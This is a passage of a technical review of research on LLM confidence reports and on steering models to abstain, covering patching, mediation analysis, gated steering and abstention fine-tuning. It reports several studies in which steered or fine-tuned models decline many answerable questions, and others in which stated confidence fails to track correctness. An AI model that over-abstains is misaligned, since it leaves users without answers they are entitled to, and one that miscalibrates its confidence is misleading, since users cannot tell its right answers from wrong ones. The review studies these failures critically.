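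Hedges are a poor measure of the confidence a model reports. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and counting how many didn't contradict it, then averaged this figure for each hedge, such as "I think". The averages were off by 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on other datasets. A "perhaps" that steering adds may therefore indicate different levels of confidence on different tasks.

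Where an experimenter steers also limits what the result can show. Zhao and colleagues steered after the model had written its answer, so their experiment could change only the report. Steering earlier can affect both the report and a later choice if both depend on the steered activations.

### Where the estimate forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer, or it might form an estimate as soon as it has finished the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues compared these two accounts in Gemma 3 27B. Their earlier result, that steering works at the line break right after the answer, favours an early estimate, because the request for a rating comes later in the prompt and the model's activations at the line break can't depend on it.

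They used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore a lost rating. When the model had been confident, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25, while restoring the next token brought back almost none.

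Noising tests whether the model needs the line break by replacing the activation there with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. This disrupted the ratings only partly, so the information probably reaches the rating by other routes too.

To test whether the activation at the line break held an estimate of confidence or the content of the answer, the researchers transplanted it from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating on a high-confidence one, and the reverse transplant raised it. Transplants between questions answered with equal confidence had much less effect.

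Kumaran and colleagues also blocked some tokens from attending to others. When the colon before the rating couldn't attend to the question or the answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed that token in about 21% of cases. With a longer prompt, this had no effect, presumably because the hundred or so tokens in between also carried the information. Those tokens contain the request for a rating, so part of the evaluation could still happen there. They regard the stored estimate as the main route but not the only one.

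The estimate seems to be separate from the signal that selects the answer. Steering the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first word, left stated confidence unchanged. (Steering the last token of the answer did work, so signals from later in the answer may still contribute.)

As the first section explained, activations at the line break explain much more of the stated confidence than token probabilities do. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information in the activations must concern correctness, since stated confidence did nearly as well as the token probabilities while overlapping with them very little,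 but the rest could concern something else.

### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's reported confidence reflects its readiness to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. In the first phase of the experiment, the model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no hint that a decision will follow. In the second, it sees its answer again and either commits, in which case a fictitious user receives the answer, or abstains with "I don't know". The rating can then be compared both with whether the answer was right and with whether the model stood by it.

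Kumaran first tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all without reasoning traces, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the models chose from labelled confidence levels, their ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

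On its own, the gap for stated confidence is unsurprising. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even if that confidence is an honest but rough estimate of correctness. Correctness is harder to predict than the model's own decision because it also depends on facts the model may not know.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither, and so interprets the result as evidence of a separate commitment component.

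This argument has a gap, because the account Kumaran wants to rule out can also produce the observed pattern. In that account, the model abstains when its noisy confidence estimate falls below a threshold, so the noise affects the decision. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in each of two answers, but noise turns the estimates into 60% and 80%. With a threshold of 70%, the model abstains on the first answer and commits to the second. The remainders, −10 and +10 percentage points, predict the decisions but contain no information about correctness.

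The result does rule out the simpler explanation that the remainder is noise that arises only when the model writes the number, because the remainder also appears in the model's later decision. Whether we call this shared part commitment or error, it influences the model's behaviour without tracking the truth.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A probe at the line break after the answer, before the model had seen the second prompt, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

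To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built two steering vectors from activations at that line break. One was the average for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence minus the average for the 100 with the lowest. The other used token probabilities in the same way. The two vectors overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed the shared part from each. For the stated-confidence vector v_c and the token-probability vector v_p, this gives

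v_sep = v_c − ((v_c · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)) v_p

If v_c = (2, 3) and v_p = (1, 0), the separated confidence vector is (0, 3), which has no component along v_p.

Kumaran added the separated vectors at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model decided. Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time to begin with. The separated token-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained. So a direction built from confidence ratings can change the separate decision to abstain, and its overlap with token probabilities doesn't explain the effect.

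This is the best evidence here that steering can change more than the report, but the main results include no random vector of the same size and don't show whether the extra abstentions fell on wrong answers. Kumaran also steered at the moment of decision, which directly affects the choice. Steering at the line break and then measuring both the rating and the decision would be a better test of whether one estimate controls both.

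### Higher confidence, same mistake

A model's confidence can also change a great deal while a choice that should depend on it barely changes. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied what happens when a prompt contains a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is B." They tested base and tuned models, none of which is a reasoning model. They measured confidence on the question without the cue, using the model's option probabilities rather than a confidence figure it stated. The measure was the margin between the right option and the next best one.

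Without steering, models were somewhat more likely to give up a right answer when this margin was small (AUROC 0.69). Raising confidence through steering did not consistently help them resist the cue. In Gemma-2-9b-it, steering moved confidence by up to 0.41 but changed the share of cued prompts on which the model chose the cued wrong option by at most 0.03. Gupta and colleagues found 13 settings, across four model families, in which steering changed confidence and kept accuracy high. Higher confidence went with less yielding to the cue in seven of these settings and with more in six.

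The choice of layer may explain part of this. The large change in Gemma-2-9b-it came from steering at layer 29. In a separate test on the same model, resetting the attention output at layer 28 reduced yielding more than resetting it at any other layer, so much of the cue's influence was probably already present before the steering was applied. A fixed vector also can't favour the right option on every question. It may only strengthen whatever preference the model already has, for example by turning scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, so the same option still scores highest.

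In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, steering at layer 23 raised confidence from 0.21 to 0.33 and lowered yielding from 70% to 55%. Confidence and yielding are therefore sometimes linked, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the other.

Reasoning before answering helped more reliably, at least in arithmetic. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, yielding fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, where reasoning gives the model less to check.

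### What calibration training changes

Training can improve a model's reported confidence without adding much to its knowledge. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, with the same reward formula as RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, average confidence was about 9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Afterwards the difference was between 16 and 36 points, depending on the dataset, so training did more than lower confidence on every answer.

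To see where the change occurred, Guo and colleagues took each layer's activations at the token where the model states its confidence and converted them into scores for each digit. The original model ended up giving high digits to both right and wrong answers. In the trained model, the late layers moved many wrong answers towards low digits.

They also compared the two models with centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The alignment stayed close to 1 at every layer. They concluded that the original model already had a weak signal of its own reliability, and that training mainly improved how the late layers map this signal to the stated number.

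This would fit Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction for accuracy and the direction for stated confidence are nearly at right angles. Training can connect the two inside the model, which adding a fixed steering vector can't do.

The evidence suggests a purely late change but doesn't establish it. Centred kernel alignment mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, so it could miss a small but important new signal. In a patching test, changing the activation at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while changing activations at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. Guo and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that the model forms its estimate over the whole response. They didn't test whether training changed the model's own choices, because their application used software to trigger evidence lookups based on the stated confidence.

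A second version of the model learned to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but its late-layer activations diverged much more from the original. Voicing doubt partway through a response may therefore require a larger change in the model's internal processing than rating the finished answer. The difference matters for reasoning models because they do both.

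### Can a direction work without being in use?

Steering shows what happens when an experimenter adds a direction to a model's activations, but not whether the model relies on that direction without steering. Later layers might respond to the added direction in ways they never respond to ordinary activations, so a direction could control abstention in an experiment but play little part in the model's usual decisions.

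Similarity between directions is weak evidence about whether steering changes the model's judgement or only its report. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice prompts without cues. Adding this difference to the base model made it choose the cued wrong option in about 87% of cases. They computed a second direction in the same way from prompts that weren't multiple-choice. Its cosine similarity to the first was about 0.7, but adding it made the model choose the cued wrong option in only 28% of cases.

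The usual control is a random vector of the same length, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. This comparison can still mislead, because vectors of equal length may not be equally strong interventions. In three of the four settings where Gupta and colleagues could compare them, the confidence direction had a larger effect on yielding than random vectors or vectors built from shuffled labels, but it also changed confidence more. Relative to the change in confidence, the control vectors affected yielding at least as much in three of the four settings.

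A random vector also can't show what the model normally does. Interventions that keep activations within their ordinary range are more informative. In the Gemma 3 experiments, Kumaran and colleagues checked that their changes were no larger than the differences between ordinary questions at the same position, and they transplanted activations that the model had produced itself. The line break's apparent role is therefore less likely to be an artefact of overly large interventions.

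Mediation analysis tests more directly whether a model normally uses a direction, by measuring how much of a natural effect passes through it. Suppose replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowers stated confidence by 40 points. An experimenter repeats the replacement but holds the activation's component along the confidence direction at its original value. If confidence now falls by only 10 points, the other 30 points, or 75% of the effect, pass through the direction.

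The patching experiment in Gemma 3 follows similar logic, but it restored the whole activation rather than one direction and recovered only part of the lost confidence. A rise in abstention after adding the vector doesn't show whether Gemma 4's judgement changed or only its report. To test that, one would have to hold the separated confidence component fixed and see whether the model still abstained on the same questions.

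### The evidence from reasoning models

Steering changes more than a reasoning model's report, since the confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues built also changes backtracking. But the extra doubt spoiled as many answers as it corrected, so the model seems to act on doubt regardless of whether its answer is right. The direction tracked final proposals in unsteered traces from only two of their three models, so its role in normal use may differ between models.

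It is hard to establish that a model normally uses an activation when the reasoning trace is long. In Magistral Small, for example, transplanting the activation at the line break shifts the rating, but disrupting that activation has little effect, so the model may not normally depend on it much.

Kumaran also ran the two-phase experiment, without steering, on four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B in thinking mode. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16, so reasoning training evidently doesn't remove the gap.

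The cause of the gap is less clear in these models because their traces were in context both when they rated their confidence and when they decided. A written "I'm not sure" could have influenced both the rating and the decision without any shared internal estimate. Saxena and Upadhyay changed decisions in this way by inserting sentences. Steering throughout a trace would leave the same ambiguity, since it changes the text that the model later reads.

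These results can be reconciled with the finding by Wang, Zhou and colleagues that reasoning models mostly ignore their stated confidence when they decide whether to answer, because AUROC measures only whether confidence ranks answered questions above those the model declines. A model that answers at 60% confidence and abstains at 50% scores perfectly on this measure, even when the penalty for errors means it should abstain below 90%. Steering such a model towards doubt might make it abstain more often, but it would still be using the wrong threshold.

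## Can steering make a model decline the right questions?

Steering can make a model decline many more questions, but applying the same steering to every question makes the model decline those it should answer almost as much as those it shouldn't. Steering only when the model's activations suggest a problem is more selective, but only for some kinds of question. Fine-tuning can be selective too, but the fine-tuned models also decline many questions they could have answered.

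### Better than a coin

A successful intervention makes a model decline more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones. Interventions usually make it decline more of both, so we need a way to tell whether the extra abstentions are concentrated on unanswerable questions.

Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones. If it then tossed a coin to decide whether to decline each remaining question, it would decline about 70 unanswerable and 55 answerable questions in total. Abstention on unanswerable questions would rise by about 30 percentage points, even though the model chose the extra questions to decline at random.

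To compare an intervention with a coin, we can calculate the share of answered questions that it turns into abstentions:

converted share = (abstention rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This assumes that the model still declines every question it declined before. The coin converts 50% of each group, while a selective intervention converts a larger share of the unanswerable questions than of the answerable ones.

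### The unanswerability direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) steered two non-reasoning models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each prompt contained a passage, a question, and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. In one example, the passage mentions what came before Early Gothic architecture, but the question is about what came after it.

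The steering direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on unanswerable and answerable questions, taken at a layer near the middle of the model and at a token between the end of the prompt and the start of the response. At a strength of +2, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged across four datasets. At −2, they declined 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

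Steering clearly controls how often the models decline, but it barely distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At −2, the models still answered 80.6% of unanswerable questions and 98% of answerable ones. Moving to +2 cut those rates by 77.4 and 93.2 points, or 96% and 95%. Randomly declining about 95% of the questions they still answered at −2 would have worked almost as well. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, about nine in ten abstentions are warranted at −2 and only about half at +2.

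These are the two extremes, and a moderate strength might give a better balance. The way Lavi and colleagues chose the direction may also have worked against selectivity. They computed a candidate for each layer and token position, added each one in turn, and kept the candidate with the highest value of

score = average of log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model's next token is "un", the start of "unanswerable". The validation set was half answerable, so a candidate that raised p from 0.2 to 0.8 on an answerable question gained as much as one that did so on an unanswerable question. A score that subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones would have favoured more selective directions.

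The same direction is much more selective when used as a detector. Lavi and colleagues measured how far each activation extends along it and classified the question as unanswerable if that distance exceeded a threshold. With Llama on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this flagged 80.3% of unanswerable questions and 14.8% of answerable ones. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of question apart, but adding the same vector to every activation doesn't make the model use it.

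### A direction for each reason to decline

A model might decline because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built a separate direction for each reason, mainly in Qwen3-4B with its reasoning ("thinking") mode on.

The questions in each pair differ in one detail, so that each direction would contain as little as possible besides the reason for declining. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer, but removing "2006" makes it ambiguous because more than one film has that title. For missing knowledge, the pairs replace a real name with an invented one, so "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" The language model Kimi-K3 generated and checked the pairs.

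Each direction is the difference in means over 64 pairs, measured at the last token of the prompt and scaled to length 1. The test used 128 other pairs for each reason, with three responses to each question. A second language model used the prompt from *AbstentionBench* to judge whether each response was an abstention.

For comparison, Itai and colleagues also built directions from separate sets of questions that didn't share a template. These directions had consistently smaller effects at the same strength, probably partly because they also captured differences in topic and style. For example, if only the first component of the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) concerns abstention, steering at strength 16 moves the activation only 9.6 along that component.

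At a strength of 16, adding either direction at some of the middle layers made Qwen3-4B decline more of the questions it should decline. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same size had no clear effect, although that control used only one response per question. Steering the early layers often produced broken text, and doubling the strength sometimes did too.

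Adding either direction also increased over-abstention, which was already visible at moderate strengths. Matching the questions closely made the steering effect stronger, but the model still declined more of the questions it should have answered.

The model may have been right to decline some of these answerable questions. Itai and colleagues count every declined answerable question as over-abstention, whether or not the model knew the answer. Their answerable questions are mostly about facts, and a model with 4 billion parameters would get many of them wrong. The judge checked for abstention but not correctness, so we can't tell how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

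The steering also affects the reasoning trace. When asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", the unsteered model reasoned that Senator Robert Dole had introduced it in 1940, when Dole was in fact a teenager. With the ambiguity direction added, the model noted in its trace that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant. Itai and colleagues conclude that steering changed the model's recognition of uncertainty. But a model steered towards ambiguity might find it even in a clear question, much as a steered model in the experiments by Nikas and colleagues made up a second Dalai Lama as a reason for doubt. The trace for the clear version of the same question would help show whether this happens.

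Steering had similar effects across layers with thinking mode off. The average correlation between the two modes was 0.94 for abstention on the questions that called for it and 0.93 for over-abstention. But correlation doesn't measure whether the effects were the same size. Effects of 10, 20 and 30 points at three layers would correlate perfectly with effects of 20, 40 and 60. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the same layers matter in both modes, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the effect doesn't depend on the mode.

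The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge are mostly separate, with a cosine similarity of 0.163 at their most effective layers. Random directions typically had similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but real. Pushing by 16 along one direction also pushes by about 2.6 along the other, which may be why steering for ambiguity also affected abstention for missing knowledge, and vice versa. A third direction, built from harmful and harmless requests, also overlaps slightly with both, so all three may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

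Qwen3-4B's activations may not contain much information about which questions are ambiguous before the model begins to reason. Itai and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations of two groups relative to the spread within each group. In the middle layers, this separation grew for real and invented names but not for clear and ambiguous questions. An ambiguity detector might work better if it read the activations after reasoning begins, since Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually identify missing information within the first quarter of the trace.

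### Declining when confidence is low

Models don't know the answers to many questions, and declining one of these is useful if the model would otherwise get it wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to decline. The tests used four non-reasoning models and 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each.

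In the first phase, the model had to choose one of four answers. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, rescaled to match accuracy, and separately asked it to state its confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for declining and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty, their topic or the availability of relevant documents did. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was 77%.

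GPT-4o got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities could have supported a much better choice of which questions to decline, since they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%.

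In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activation on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the difference to its activations, or subtracted it from them, on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of the 500 questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest setting towards doubt and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards confidence.

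| Per 100 questions | Towards confidence | Towards doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 49.9 | 19.8 |
| Answered incorrectly | 43.1 | 13.7 |
| Declined | 7.0 | 66.5 |

Going from the strongest steering towards confidence to the strongest steering towards doubt removed 68% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. This is somewhat better than declining questions at random, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 53.7% to 59.2%, but the model lost 30 right answers while avoiding 29 wrong ones.

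Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the earlier scoring rule, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, the doubtful setting is the best of the three options only in a narrow range, when λ is between about 1.02 and 1.45. The confident setting scores higher below that range, and declining every question scores higher above it.

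Part of the problem is that Gemma 3 27B's token probabilities and activations gave little indication of which answers were right. The token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe on the activations did no better, at 0.59. By the same bell-curve calculation, a model that answered only the third of the questions with the highest token probabilities would get about 65% of them right.

Kumaran and colleagues also built the steering vector only from questions that the model had answered correctly, so that performance wouldn't influence it. This is sensible for studying confidence, but it means the vector can't represent a difference between right and wrong answers.

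They then used mediation analysis to find out how steering changes the rate of abstention. Here this meant measuring two possible causes and using regression to estimate how much of the effect passed through each. One was a shift of confidence between the real options and the option to decline:

shift = (change in confidence in the best real option) − (change in confidence in declining)

Steering affected how often the model declined in two ways. It shifted the model's confidence, and it changed the model's policy, meaning how likely it was to decline at a given level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change of policy for 26.2%. These aren't shares of a fixed total, because a direct effect of −0.32 also remained out of a total effect of −0.82. The paper concludes that steering mainly changes confidence and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

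The figure of 67.1% is less informative than it looks, because the shift is almost the same as the decision. The model always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any real option. Without steering, the best real option had an average confidence of 0.37 and declining had 0.25. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.33, the shift is −0.07 − 0.08 = −0.15, and the model now declines. Any intervention that changed this choice would have to change the two probabilities. Measuring the model's confidence in its answer under steering, with no option to decline, would be a better way to show that steering changed that confidence.

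In the fourth phase, the researchers told the model to decline if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o declined more often and its remaining answers became more accurate. But it followed the instruction only loosely: when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B largely ignored the threshold with the original wording, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, it declined more than 80% of the questions at the 100% threshold. The researchers used the paraphrase that produced the highest rate.

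### Steering only when a detector fires

If the activations show which questions are unanswerable, the software can use this information to decide when to steer. The steered activation becomes

h′ = h + g(x)v

where g(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the question x. A perfect gate would be 1 for every unanswerable question and 0 for every answerable one. Liu and colleagues used the same principle in reasoning models when they inserted a warning at points where a probe detected an unanswerable question.

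Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tested gated steering mainly in LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images and isn't a reasoning model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To find useful features, they made image questions unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the correct answer from the options. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly declined than when it correctly answered.

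The method adds three features associated with declining and subtracts three associated with answering. The gate strengthens the steering when the features for declining are already active. The steering applies only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the response.

The table shows results on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice image questions with an "Unanswerable" option. The last two columns compare each method with the unsteered model.

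| Method | Right on answerable | Declined unanswerable | Right answers lost | Unanswerable converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% | – | – |
| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 17% | 15% |
| Reject answers the model doubts | 30.4% | 48.5% | 19% | 23% |
| Ordinary steering vector | 33.1% | 45.2% | 12% | 18% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 16% | 26% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 84% | 91% |

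The fixed bonus, which adds the same amount to the score for "Unanswerable" every time, was no more selective than declining at random. Dr. No lost about as many right answers as the fixed bonus but declined seven percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. An ordinary steering vector made from whole activations was almost as selective as Dr. No, so the sparse features may add little here.

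Results on other tests were uneven. Hasanov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from a family that can write reasoning traces, on text questions. They used features from SUM, the set of altered maths problems that Song and colleagues used for training. The next table gives one score for each test. For the three LLaVA tests, the score is the share of question pairs in which the model answered the solvable version correctly and declined the unsolvable one. For the two Qwen tests, it is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones, which is low if either is low. "Rejection" means discarding answers when a measure of uncertainty is high, and its score is for the best of six such measures.

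| Test | Unsteered | Prompt | Rejection | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA: image doesn't match the question | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA: options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA: right option is missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen: maths | 71.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen: multi-step factual questions | 61.1 | 51.6 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

Steering worked best on maths, where abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2% and accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. By the coin measure, steering made Qwen decline 59% of the unanswerable problems it had been answering and lose 3% of its right answers. In the table, Dr. No alone beats the abstention prompt in only one of the three LLaVA tests, although Hasanov and colleagues write that it does so in all three. Combining Dr. No with the prompt did slightly better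 than the prompt alone in all three.

They suggest that the features mainly represent a mismatch between the question and the image or options. When the right option is simply missing, nothing else looks wrong. But the data used to find the features included questions with the right option removed, so a lack of such examples can't be the whole explanation. Of the unanswerable examples, they kept only those that the unsteered model had correctly declined. In the later test, LLaVA declined 32.3% of the questions with a missing option, compared with 78.1% of those with the wrong image, so it probably failed to decline many missing-option questions in the original data too. The features would then mostly represent problems that already led the model to decline. The gate has the same limitation, because it opens when those features are active.

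A gate may also need a new threshold for each kind of question. Lavi and colleagues took their direction and threshold for Llama from SQuAD and applied them to MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The direction carried over fairly well, and better than the threshold did. With the SQuAD threshold, the detector flagged 97.9% of unanswerable questions, but also 83.6% of answerable ones. Resetting the threshold with examples from MuSiQue changed these figures to 76.7% and 22.8%.

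If a detector is good enough to control steering, the software could decline whenever the detector fires, without steering the model. The main results for Dr. No include rejection based on output uncertainty but not rejection based on the gate alone, so they don't show what steering adds to the gate. Gated steering could still do better if a weak signal leads the model to reconsider the question and sometimes answer it.

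### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Training a model to abstain doesn't remove the trade-off either. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern features that the game's wiki documented only after the cutoff date of the researchers' copy, so the retrieved pages shouldn't contain the answer, and in most cases the model's training data shouldn't either.

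When the models received five passages from the wiki with each question, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, declined 89.3% but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The passages included the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only a small share of the answerable questions it declined.

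Even so, the fine-tuning was selective. It made the model decline 83% of the unanswerable questions that the original model had failed to decline, but at most 56% of the answerable ones. If it had made the model decline questions at random at that 83% rate, the model would have attempted no more than 17% of the answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues describe Trust-Align 3B and two other models fine-tuned to abstain as moving along the trade-off frontier rather than beyond it. The frontier is the set of best combinations of caution and coverage reached by the other models in the study, some of which are much larger. A small model could therefore get better at choosing which questions to decline without going beyond the frontier.

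The results also depend on what counts as declining. When given an unanswerable question about how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as abstention, because the model had no way to know that the item didn't exist. By this standard, switching reasoning on without retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. This result changes if such denials count as abstentions, so a study of steering in reasoning models would need to report them separately.

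Retrieving relevant passages for the models raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In 33 of the 40, the model both declined more of the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones. But when the models could request up to two more rounds of passages, average correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

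## Does steering doubt reduce hallucination?

Steering an instruction-tuned model towards doubt can make it state fewer false things with confidence, with a small loss of right answers, if the steering applies only where the model's answers vary between attempts. The model declines some questions it would have got wrong and hedges on others. Steering towards confidence has also lowered a hallucination rate, but by a different measure. Neither result comes from a model known to have been writing long reasoning traces.

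### Three ways for the rate to fall

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions without hedging and gets 60 right. Its 40 wrong answers are confident hallucinations. Steering could cut these to 30 by correcting answers or by making the model decline or hedge. The table shows two cases of declining, one where the model declines questions it had answered wrong and one where it declines questions at random.

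| What changes | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Ten wrong answers become right | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| The model declines ten questions it had wrong | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 67% |
| The model declines a random quarter | 45 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 60% |
| The model hedges ten wrong answers | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60% |

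Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and steering makes it correct, decline or hedge 10 of those answers. Only correcting them adds right answers. Declining lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, to 90% if the model declines only questions it would get wrong. If it declines at random, avoiding 10 wrong answers also loses 15 right ones, and coverage falls to 75%. Hedging keeps coverage at 100% but leaves the number of false statements unchanged. A paper that counts every wrong answer would still report a hallucination rate of 40%, while one that counts only confident errors would report 30%. A model that hedged every answer would bring the confident error rate to zero, but its hedges wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

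### Making the wording match the variation

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compare two kinds of uncertainty. Semantic uncertainty is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sample ten answers, group those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

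where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when McDonald's sold a million burgers, four of the ten replies said it couldn't tell, three said 1954 or 1955 (which the method put in one group), and the other three each formed a group of their own. The entropy is 1.42. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30.

Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt an answer's wording expresses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reads each answer and scores how decisive it sounds from 0 to 1, and verbal uncertainty is one minus that score. The two kinds of uncertainty often differ. In the smaller Llama model, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Many of the wrong answers changed from sample to sample but sounded sure every time.

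The steering direction is the mean activation for questions with a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9, minus the mean for questions at 0.05 or below. Activations are taken at the last token of the question, and the difference is scaled to length 1. Adding this direction made three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

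The choice of examples probably makes this a direction for declining more than for hedging. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that opens with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" still scores 0.6 for decisiveness, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the group at 0.9 and above must consist largely of refusals. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which the model was asked for the third river around Manhattan. Without steering, it correctly named the Harlem River. With gentle steering, it named the river but said it was uncertain, and with strong steering, it said it couldn't verify the name.

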